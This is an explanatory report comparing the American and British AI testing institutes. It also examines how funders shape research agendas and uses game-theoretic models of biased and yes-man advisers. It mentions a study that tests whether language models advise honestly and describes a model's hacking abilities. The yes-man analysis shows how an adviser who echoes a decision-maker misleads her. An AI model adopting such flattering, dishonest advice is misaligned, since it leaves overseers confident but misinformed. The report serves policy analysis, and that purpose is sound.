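On 8 November AP reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP's sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. AP did not name the office, so its story may describe the plan from October or a looser arrangement. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. No official document has set out the new reporting line, but an informal line does not need one. An official can't easily appeal against an instruction from someone who is not formally their manager, and Congress will find it harder to work out who gave the instruction.

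Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicise decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or lead CAISI to change or mute its findings, but they did not point to any altered finding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected more broadly that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

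The leadership has changed again since then. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Cairncross is leaving and that Trump supported firing him. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will run Cairncross's office for now. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's work on AI. Nobody has said publicly whether CAISI staff still report to the cyber director's office. If they do, one of their managers is now the country's top intelligence official.

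Congress may find out why the reports stopped. Lawmakers began asking in August, according to AP, and Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders' promises to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House.

Meanwhile the administration is relying more on auditors hired by the companies. The Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) says that AI companies told officials at a meeting that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to check whether they are keeping the voluntary agreement they signed in September. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing would have if companies choose their own evaluators.

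### The British institute

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government formed in 2023 with £100 million and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament passed no law to create it, so ministers can rename it, change its purpose or close it without new legislation.

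Labour won the general election in July 2024 and kept the institute. Labour ministers said that year they would give it a legal footing, but they had not done so by February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

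Four months later, Lutnick also removed "safety" from the American institute's name, moved its work away from social harms and gave more weight to national security. But he made CAISI partly a representative of American industry, whereas Kyle had narrowed the British institute's work without giving it the job of promoting British companies.

UK AISI has continued to publish. In October 2026 it released technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and test advanced models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with discovering several weaknesses, and CAISI with none, in the safety documents they issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

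This comparison favours the British institute, but it doesn't show that CAISI's testers are worse. Companies decide what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have given its findings to officials or developers privately. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk. But anyone can check the companies' documents, so the funding matters less for this comparison than for the article's account of private arguments in the White House.

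UK AISI's staff have close links to the centre of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, for example through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

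These links could make it harder for UK AISI to criticise the government. Leung would be in an awkward position if her institute found a serious flaw in a model that the prime minister wanted public services to use. Transformer reports no case of ministers blocking the institute's work, but the public might never learn of a report that ministers had blocked.

### How much more money does the British institute have?

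Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while AP puts it at about eight times. The figures probably differ because the two outlets count CAISI's funding differently.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, which is the figure AP uses. Transformer puts the total at $15 million a year because it also counts a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. UK AISI's website has given its funding as £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is 8.6 times CAISI's funding without the loan and 5.7 times its funding with it.

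The lower ratio better describes what CAISI can spend now, but the higher one better describes what it can rely on, because the loan is temporary. Both are much higher than the 2024 figures would give. Araujo and colleagues reported £100 million for UK AISI until 2030, which would be less than £20 million a year if spread evenly, so the British budget has evidently grown a lot while CAISI's regular budget has stayed at $10 million.

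UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. It has nearly six times the money, so somewhat less than twice as much per person. The extra money could pay for computing power, outside contractors or higher salaries.

A flat budget also buys less testing as AI systems become more complicated. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers now have to examine every step the agent took, because it may have made a serious mistake even if it booked the right flight.

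### Why did the institutes fare so differently?

The table sets out the main differences and similarities. The figures for money use the calculations above.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money, 2026 | About $15 million a year, a third of it from a loan | About $86 million a year |
| Staff | Fewer than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Recent leadership | A director for four days, a replacement for a few months, then an acting director | An interim director from GCHQ, appointed in September 2025 |
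| Law of its own | None | None |
| Change of governing party | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Change of name | June 2025 and autumn 2026 | February 2025 |
| Link to the head of government | Informal reporting to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister |
| Public work since June 2026 | An assessment of a Chinese model, and joint guidance | Technical guidance, and findings in developers' safety documents |

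Money probably explains part of the difference in output. An institute with several times the budget can test more models for longer, so it should find more weaknesses. But cost wasn't the reason Burns left after four days or officials stopped the public reports, and CAISI's regular budget was the same before and after both.

Staff numbers also don't guarantee influence. CAISI had skilled and experienced testers, but officials could still ignore it. Stable leadership may matter more. CAISI's leaders left too soon to build relationships with the people who made decisions. UK AISI has also relied on an interim director, but he came from an intelligence agency that other officials already knew.

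Political alignment better explains what happened in 2026. The Trump administration inherited CAISI from an opponent, wanted fewer restrictions on AI companies and was feuding with the company that had employed Burns. Labour also inherited its institute from an opponent, but it already supported testing advanced models, so it had less reason to interfere. A change of party therefore seems less dangerous to an institute than a change in what the government wants from it.

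Differences between the two systems of government may also have played a part. A British prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons and can settle disputes between ministers, so an institute with the prime minister's support is fairly secure, though it has little protection if the prime minister turns against it. In Washington, the president's staff, cabinet departments, security agencies and Congress compete for control of the same policy, and CAISI was one of the things they fought over. Neither institute had a legal basis, so the lack of one can't explain the difference.

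Personal links help an institute only if the people in power trust whoever it is linked to. Leung's second job gives UK AISI a way to reach the prime minister. Burns, however, apparently lost the directorship because he had worked at Anthropic.

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government was deciding whether to cut off the products of one of its own most valuable companies. The British government faced no comparable decision about Mythos or Fable. UK AISI may look more influential partly because its advice has not yet clashed with interests that large.

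Two cases aren't enough to tell which of these explanations matters most. Britain's institute has more money, more staff, a friendlier government, better connections and fewer powerful domestic companies to upset, all of which probably help it. To isolate the effect of money, for example, a researcher would need an institute with a large budget and a hostile government, or a small budget and a friendly one. The institutes in Japan and elsewhere might be such cases.

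Following one institute over time can narrow the possible causes a little. CAISI lost its director and its freedom to publish within about two months, while its regular budget, its legal basis and the American system of government stayed the same. Something else must have triggered those losses. The most likely triggers are the alarm over Mythos's hacking abilities, the feud with Anthropic and the growing influence of security officials. These also overlap, so the comparison can't fully separate them.

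### Would a place closer to the White House help CAISI?

AP reports that some people see the move towards the White House as an opportunity for CAISI to gain more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the decisions.

The Mythos and Fable episode supports them. The people who settled the matter worked in or near the White House, while CAISI's leader was only marginally involved in the discussion. Someone based in the White House might at least have been present. Leung's position suggests that regular contact with the head of government can be useful to a testing institute, and Reuters notes that CAISI already has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

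Leung takes the institute's knowledge to the prime minister, and the institute continues to publish. But in the American arrangement, as the anonymous officials describe it, White House staff supervise the testers. CAISI may already have tried a version of this. If the Commerce official's account is correct, Cairncross and Kratsios had been helping to manage CAISI since about April, and in the following months it stopped most of its public reports and still had little say over Mythos and Fable.

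It is also uncertain whether CAISI will get more money. The executive branch found it the $10 million loan, but Congress controls the regular budget, and a House committee's spending ceiling currently limits a pending bill to authorising at most $20 million a year. Democrats will control both chambers from January. They may well want to pay for more AI testing, but probably not if the testers answer to the president's staff and the public never sees the results.

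The move could increase CAISI's influence and still reduce its independence. The clearest sign that it had kept some independence would be a published assessment of a leading American model, especially one with findings inconvenient for the White House.

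## How do funders shape what gets studied?

Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and people who disliked that instruction could describe it to a journalist. Sponsors rarely need to be so direct. They can influence which questions an organisation studies without changing any of its findings. This is agenda capture, the drift of an organisation's questions towards what its sponsor wants studied. It is hard to spot because every report the organisation publishes may be accurate.

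### How it happens and what signs it leaves

Suppose a foundation worries mainly about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and gives a small think tank a two-year grant to study the subject. The think tank recruits two biologists, but has no money for its planned study of AI in hiring. As the grant nears its end, the director wants to keep the biologists employed, so she proposes more work on biological weapons. One of them has come to think the danger is exaggerated, but he puts off publishing that view until the foundation has decided on the new grant.

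The foundation has affected which questions the think tank could afford to study, whom it hired, what it proposed at renewal and what a member of staff declined to write. The foundation asked for only one of these things, and may never hear about the unwritten paper. The table lists a sign of each effect and a reason to treat that sign with caution.

| How the sponsor shapes the agenda | What an outsider might see | What else could explain it |
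|---|---|---|
| It pays for some questions and not others | The organisation's topics shift after a grant begins | The sponsor chose an organisation that was already moving that way |
| Its money decides who is hired | New staff come mostly from the sponsor's favoured subject or circle | Few people have the necessary skills |
| It can refuse to renew a grant | Criticism of the sponsor dries up before a decision, or a critical organisation loses its grant | The work was poor, or the sponsor's priorities changed |
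| Staff avoid subjects that might offend it | Outsiders publish on an obvious question and the organisation never does | Staff thought the question unimportant |

Anyone can look for signs of a funder's influence by counting an organisation's reports and reading its job advertisements. These signs are most useful when there is a comparison, such as the same organisation before the grant or a similar one that did not get it. To learn about papers that were never written, a researcher needs confidential interviews or internal documents.

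### The evidence from medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship because most clinical trials declare who paid for them, which lets researchers compare large numbers of trials. For their scoping review, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) searched three databases up to September 2017 and included 36 studies. A scoping review maps the existing research on a question without necessarily combining it into one estimate.

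Nineteen of the studies compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tends to favour work on things it can sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed that companies reshaped whole fields by paying for research on topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten asked researchers about their experiences and found that they generally knew sponsorship could affect their priorities.

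*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's team, which looked at research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Lack of exercise does harm health, so the projects could have been accurate, but someone who relied on them would learn much more about exercise than about what the sponsors sold. *The Science for Profit Model* treats this as a deliberate corporate strategy, in which a company pays for research that may be sound but whose focus guarantees a result that is safe for the company.

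Comparing topics at a single time can't show whether a company changed researchers' interests or chose researchers who already shared its interests. The difference matters when judging the researchers, but less to a legislator, who receives the same lopsided set of studies either way. There is also some disagreement about the size of the effect. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites research that found commercial ties had not significantly skewed university agendas, and warns that surveys can miss the effect because researchers may not notice what influences them.

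The evidence on results is stronger. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of drug and medical device studies, included 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored research with other research. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies without industry sponsorship found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The review rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

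The sponsored studies did no worse than independent ones on the usual checks for bias, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than in independent studies. The choice of question probably explains some of the remaining difference. A 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a perfectly run trial of this kind does not test whether a competitor's drug is better.

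These findings apply best to tests of AI models, because a company that pays for tests of its own product could choose a weak model for comparison or test for a danger it already knows its model avoids. Most AI policy research has no result that clearly favours a product, so there is no reason to expect the figure of 1.27 to apply to it. The food study is a better guide to that research because it concerns which subjects get attention.

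### Think tanks and nuclear weapons

Researchers have studied think tanks much less than drug trials, but one useful study covers nuclear weapons policy. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, by Egeland and Pelopidas, summarises their survey of the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and their interviews with analysts and grant managers. All 45 think tanks acknowledged money from companies that make nuclear weapons, governments that rely on them, or both.

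Outright censorship was rare, though one analyst described how a major funder's intervention ended an entire project. Most of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and some feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. Egeland and Pelopidas think the most important effect is that funders choose which questions and institutions get money at all. One interviewee argued that whoever decides the questions controls the debate without having to supply the answers.

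Every think tank in the sample took this kind of money, so the study has no comparison group without it. Think tanks might be cautious about disarmament because of their funders, or because people who join foreign policy think tanks already tend to accept nuclear deterrence. Most did not disclose the size of each donation, so Egeland and Pelopidas could not check whether those that received more were more cautious. The interviews are still good evidence that self-censorship happens, since analysts have little reason to invent an embarrassing fact about themselves.

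AI policy resembles nuclear policy in that both are security subjects with few specialists and few funders. But the funders may push research in different directions. The nuclear funders mostly had a stake in keeping things as they were, whereas Open Philanthropy, which funded much early AI policy work, wanted more attention to the dangers of AI.

### Government money

The US government is a large sponsor of think tank research, but most of the money goes to RAND. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* counted at least $1.49 billion in federal funding for 50 prominent American think tanks from 2019 to 2023. RAND received more than $1.4 billion of it, mostly from the Defense Department, so the other 49 shared less than $90 million.

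The count is a minimum because the Quincy Institute relied on the think tanks' own disclosures and used the lower end of any range, and 18 of the 50 disclosed almost nothing about their donors. The institute is itself a think tank and opposes what it sees as an overly militarised foreign policy. The figures also predate the current administration, which has sharply cut federal funding of think tanks, according to an interview published by the Human Rights Foundation.

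RAND's share is so large because it runs FFRDCs, research centres that work mainly for a federal sponsor. An agency that funds such a centre openly pays for answers to its own questions. Quincy's count shows that RAND would have great difficulty replacing its main sponsor. The count does not separate AI from other subjects, and Quincy does not claim that the money changed any of RAND's findings. RAND protects itself from another kind of sponsor by refusing funds from companies, or parts of companies, whose main business is supplying the Defense Department.

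The evidence of government interference is better in public health research. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published trials of interventions on diet, exercise, sexual health or substance use, and received answers about 104 of 208 trials. Eighteen percent of respondents reported at least one of seven kinds of pressure from a funder, such as reluctance to publish an unfavourable result or a request to change a conclusion.

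The rate of reported pressure was 28% where the funder was a ministry, local council or similar body, and 19% where it was a government agency that only funds research. Nobody with a purely philanthropic or industry sponsor reported any pressure. The 28% and 19% represent nine and five people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The survey also missed any trial whose sponsor had stopped publication.

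A department with a policy to defend would plausibly be a more difficult sponsor than a science agency. McCrabb and colleagues mention an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, who reported that Parliament had decided on minimum alcohol prices without key findings that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed. An AI organisation choosing between a science agency's grant and a contract with the department that will use its research would probably have more freedom with the grant, although the contract might get its work read sooner.

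### The dispute over Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is an American nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, incubated the fellowship on a trial basis before Horizon became a separate organisation. It also gave almost $3 million to support the 2022 fellows. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

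*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, Fortune, 2023) summarises an October 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, led the chamber's work on AI, and his three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017.

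Critics cited by Politico saw a conflict of interest in a private funder paying people who worked on rules it cared about. They also feared that the fellows belonged to a network that would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. The second complaint is a charge of agenda capture, in this case of Congress.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's 2023 interview *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. Horizon refused money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot also pointed out that some critics of AI companies used to work for them.

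The Washington Examiner repeated the conflict-of-interest charge in 2025. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon has said it does not screen applicants for their views. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Two others, according to profiles on Horizon's website, had worked on export controls for advanced technology, a policy that many people in Open Philanthropy's circle support.

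Neither article reports that anyone instructed the fellows, so Horizon's reply is persuasive on that point. It is less persuasive about the agenda, because the sponsor had already decided that Congress should get free specialists in AI and biotechnology. A senator whose office receives an AI specialist will probably do more on AI, whatever the specialist thinks of the risks. Congress did need the expertise, and Zwetsloot thinks government should eventually have it permanently in-house. But offices that needed help with housing or tax got nothing from this sponsor.

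The critics have not shown that the fellows changed any law. Their most suggestive case is Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not answer the Examiner's question about the fellow's role. A Republican senator worried about China could easily have written the same bill without help. A better test would compare how offices changed after a fellow arrived with how similar offices without fellows changed over the same period.

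The dispute also involves RAND and CSET, the research centre at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder when Zwetsloot worked at the centre. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, was leading RAND by 2023 and had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. RAND has also hosted Horizon fellows. People with the right contacts may well have found jobs more easily in this circle, but few people knew both AI and policy at the time. Zwetsloot recalled that CSET often found it easier to hire policy specialists and teach them about AI than to risk hiring engineers with no policy experience.

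### How outsiders can pay government staff

Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in federal agencies and in Congress. This is right for agencies but seems to be wrong for congressional offices. The Act lets universities, qualifying nonprofits and some other bodies lend staff to a federal agency while still paying them. Its definition of an agency includes a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but not members' offices or committees, which host fellows under House and Senate rules.

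People on loan to an agency must follow federal conflict-of-interest law, which mainly concerns financial interests. A chip company's employee helping to write rules on chip sales would be an obvious problem. The law does much less to address the influence of a foundation that believes AI is dangerous, because the foundation makes no money from a rule that reflects its belief. Disclosing each fellow's outside sponsor can help, because colleagues and the public can then take the sponsor's interests into account.

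### Company money

Companies have the clearest financial stake in AI policy. According to Lazzaro, five of the largest technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) together paid almost $69 million for federal lobbying in 2022. They had to report that spending, but American law does not require think tanks to disclose their donors publicly. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics quoted by the Quincy Institute, argues that funding think tanks can be as valuable as lobbying because it is less regulated.

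The defence industry shows what companies may hope to gain by funding think tanks. The largest Pentagon contractors gave the 50 think tanks in Quincy's count more than $34.7 million over five years. One grant manager whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed worked for a company involved in producing nuclear weapon systems. The company funded think tanks to improve its reputation, and hoped they would hesitate to say anything that harmed its interests. The manager was not much interested in the research.

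An AI company could shape what gets studied without paying for anything false. A developer that feared strict liability for accidents could fund careful studies of how users misuse AI and leave studies of careless design to other funders. The reports would be useful, but officials would have more evidence about misuse than about careless design. A think tank could guard against this by adopting a rule like RAND's and refusing money from AI developers, though it would then need another sponsor.

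### Do several sponsors solve the problem?

An organisation with several donors can survive the loss of one. A think tank with five equal donors can publish a report that one of them hates and lose at most a fifth of its income. But if the donors dislike different things, cautious staff may avoid more subjects than they would with a single donor.

Whether sponsors want different things also matters. The 45 nuclear policy think tanks had many donors among them, but funders who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons gave very little by comparison. Adding another weapons company to a donor list would not have made it easier to write about disarmament. The Health Effects Institute is in a better position because its two sponsors have opposing interests.

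Clinical trials offer a rough test of mixed funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 (80%) where industry shared the cost with others. Some of this difference may have nothing to do with the other sponsors, because companies may pay the whole cost of a trial when they are confident of success.

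### One foundation or one agency?

Many AI organisations have one dominant sponsor, so they often have to choose between depending on a foundation and depending on a government agency. A foundation seems less likely to interfere with individual findings. In the survey by McCrabb and colleagues, no researcher with purely philanthropic funding reported any pressure, although the numbers were small. The Quincy Institute describes how the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, let the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates comment on a draft report about Iran. A senior figure at the council said that government and corporate partners commented on drafts, while foundations mostly did not. The report's author accepted some of the ambassador's smaller changes and kept her main argument.

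A foundation can leave a field entirely. According to the Wilson Center, the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations stopped funding nuclear security work because they saw few chances to change policy, and the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations later left for similar reasons. An organisation doing excellent work could lose its income because nuclear-armed states had not changed their policies. Agencies can withdraw too, as the recent federal cuts show, but Congress can ask an agency to explain itself and can restore the money, while nobody outside a foundation has those powers over it.

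One foundation can also fund a large part of a small field. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, Horizon, the Center for AI Safety and, through Rethink Priorities, IAPS. A legislator who heard the same warning from all four might count it as four independent opinions, even though the same foundation had partly funded them all. Each might have reached that view on its own, but the legislator would need to know about the shared funding to judge how much weight their agreement deserved.

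The safer kind of sponsor depends on the research question. A study of whether the government sets its classified threshold for AI models too high should probably not rely on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A study of whether catastrophic risks from AI are exaggerated should probably not rely on a foundation that has spent years funding work to prevent them.

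## When should a decision-maker believe an adviser who is close, or one who is independent?

A minister who can't check a technical report has to judge it partly by who wrote it. She may know that the adviser's main funder worries about biological weapons, or that the adviser needs her department to renew his contract. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have used mathematical models to work out how much a minister should believe an adviser. Some models cover advisers whose goals differ from the minister's, and others cover advisers who need her approval. "Close" can mean that an adviser shares the minister's goals or that he depends on her, and the models give very different predictions for the two cases.

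### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it can't be verified. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a decision-maker can learn from such messages when the adviser wants something slightly different.

The simplest version of their model uses a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number is how dangerous a new AI model is, and the adviser knows it but the minister doesn't. The minister wants the strictness of restrictions to match the danger, so if the danger is 0.4 she wants to set them at 0.4. The adviser wants them stricter by a fixed amount b, his bias, and she knows this. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and their preferred level, so if the danger is θ and the decision is y, the minister loses (y − θ)² and the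 adviser loses (y − θ − b)².

If the adviser and the decision-maker want the same outcome (b = 0), he can tell her the exact number and she can believe it. Dean (2017), in the Columbia University lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, gives the example of a bomb disposal squad, whose members have no reason to mislead each other.

Exact reports stop being credible as soon as the adviser has any bias. Suppose the bias, b, is 0.05 and the minister takes every report literally. When the danger is 0.40, the adviser reports 0.45 and gets the decision he wants. If she learns to subtract 0.05, he adds 0.10, and so on until she has no reason to trust the exact figure.

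The adviser can still give the minister a rough idea of the danger. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium, where neither person gains by changing their behaviour alone, the adviser in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which one the danger falls in. The minister then sets the restrictions at the middle of that interval. The wording of the messages doesn't matter, and Dean notes that the adviser could use the names of football teams, provided the minister knew what each one meant.

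The adviser's bias, b, determines where the intervals begin and end. If the danger falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise he would misreport nearby values. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives that, with N intervals, the length of interval i is 1/N + 2b(2i − N − 1). The lowest interval is the shortest and must be longer than zero, so the largest possible number of messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

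For b = 0.05, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1. Four give 1.2, which is too high, so the adviser can send at most three.
2. The intervals have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467.
3. The minister's three possible decisions are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. If the danger is 0.133, the adviser would like 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.3.
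4. Within an interval, her average loss is the square of its length divided by 12, according to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same game to test the honesty of language models. Averaging over the three intervals, weighted by how likely each one is, gives about 0.016.

Without advice, she would choose 0.5 every time and lose an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 removes about four-fifths of that loss, even though he never tells her the number. The table shows the best she can hope for at different levels of bias.

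| Adviser's bias | Most messages he can send | Cut points | Minister's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number, so he can report exactly | None needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells her nothing | None | 0.083 |

An adviser with a bias of 0.2 can only report whether the danger is above or below 0.1. A report of "above 0.1" is almost useless because it covers nine-tenths of the scale. A report of "below 0.1" is precise, and the decision-maker can believe it because an adviser who wants strict rules gains nothing by understating a serious danger.

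These figures assume that the adviser and the decision-maker settle on the most informative equilibrium, but there is always another in which the decision-maker ignores whatever the adviser says. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, and supplied a correct proof of the same result.

The adviser suffers from her distrust too. His average loss is hers plus b², so with a bias of 0.2 he loses about 0.101. If he could commit to reporting the exact truth, he would lose only 0.04. An AI testing organisation with strong views on regulation might therefore gain influence by announcing its methods in advance and promising to publish whatever it finds, as long as it can't easily break the promise.

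### How people behave in the laboratory

Crawford's review lecture *Modeling Strategic Communication* (2017) describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher.

In theory, a sender who wants the receiver to choose 1 higher can only reveal whether the number is 1, and a sender who wants the choice to be 2 higher can't say anything useful. The real senders exaggerated, but their messages contained more truth than the theory allows. Receivers believed them too much and usually chose numbers that were too high on average. As the theory predicts, communication was better when the two players wanted similar things.

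The players were volunteers in a laboratory, so officials who deal with lobbyists every week may well be more suspicious than they were. But if ministers behave at all like the receivers, they will probably correct too little for an adviser's known bias.

### Advice that goes against the adviser's leaning

A biased adviser may be more useful than a neutral one when he says something unexpected. In *The value of biased information* (1985), Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker can do best by consulting a biased source, even if neutral advice is just as easy to get.

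Suppose half of all new AI models are dangerous and a minister has to decide which to allow. A worried tester calls 95% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 50% of safe ones. A neutral tester is right 80% of the time about both kinds.

Out of 1,000 models, the worried tester calls 275 safe, and 250 of those are safe, so his "safe" raises the probability of safety from 50% to about 91%. He calls the other 725 dangerous, and 475 of those are dangerous, so his "dangerous" raises the probability of danger only to about 66%. Either verdict from the neutral tester raises the corresponding probability to 80%.

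Which tester the minister should prefer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The table counts the mistakes over 1,000 models if she follows the tester's verdict, with the harm of wrongly blocking a safe model set to 1.

| Whom the minister follows | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models allowed | Total cost if both mistakes are equally bad | Total cost if allowing a dangerous model is six times as bad |
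|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and she blocks every model | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Neutral tester | 100 | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| Worried tester | 250 | 25 | 275 | 400 |

If allowing a dangerous model is as bad as blocking a safe one, the neutral tester is more useful. If it is six times as bad, the decision-maker would do better to block every model than to follow the neutral tester, because he is wrong too often when he calls a model safe. Only the worried tester's advice should then change her mind. With these numbers, the worried tester is the more useful of the two whenever allowing a dangerous model is between two and ten times as bad as blocking a safe one. Above ten times, she should block every model whatever either tester says.

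In this example a cautious minister gains from a cautious tester. This fits Calvert's finding that a rational decision-maker will sometimes choose sources that share her leaning. The minister's choice is rational, even though it looks closed-minded, because she was going to block the model anyway and only advice that could persuade her to allow it would be useful. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy, where a leader may learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected warning than from a neutral adviser's warning.

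An AI company's warning about its own model is more believable than its reassurance only if the company wants the public to think the model is safe, because the warning then goes against its interest. A warning that a model is very good at hacking may also advertise its capability. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities could have helped or harmed its business, so a reader could not be sure whether the company was speaking against its own interest.

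To use advice this way, the minister must know which way the adviser leans. The worried tester in this example also has fixed habits. A tester who understood how much weight a "safe" verdict from him carried might start using it strategically, and Crawford and Sobel's model would then apply again.

### Yes men

An adviser can share all of the minister's goals and still mislead her if she judges him by whether he agrees with her. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) studies firms where supervisors judge workers' performance subjectively. Firms do this to encourage effort, but it also gives workers a reason to report what they think the supervisor believes.

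In a simplified example, suppose a minister's hunch about whether a model is dangerous is right 60% of the time, her adviser's test is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The adviser keeps his job if his report matches her hunch. If he reports his test honestly, it will match 56% of the time. If he knows her hunch and repeats it, it will match every time, but she will learn nothing from his test.

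She then learns nothing from him and is still right only 60% of the time. But if she thinks he is reporting honestly, she will take his agreement as confirmation and believe she has an 86% chance of being right. A yes man can therefore be worse than no adviser, because he makes her more confident without making her better informed.

A decision-maker could stop her adviser from matching his report to her hunch by keeping the hunch to herself. If he has to guess what she thinks, his best guess is whatever his test shows. Keeping quiet is easier for a supervisor in a firm than for a minister, who gives speeches and belongs to a party with published policies. The decision-maker could also judge the adviser by what happens later, since his test is right more often than her hunch. But if she blocks a model because he called it dangerous, nobody may ever find out whether he was right.

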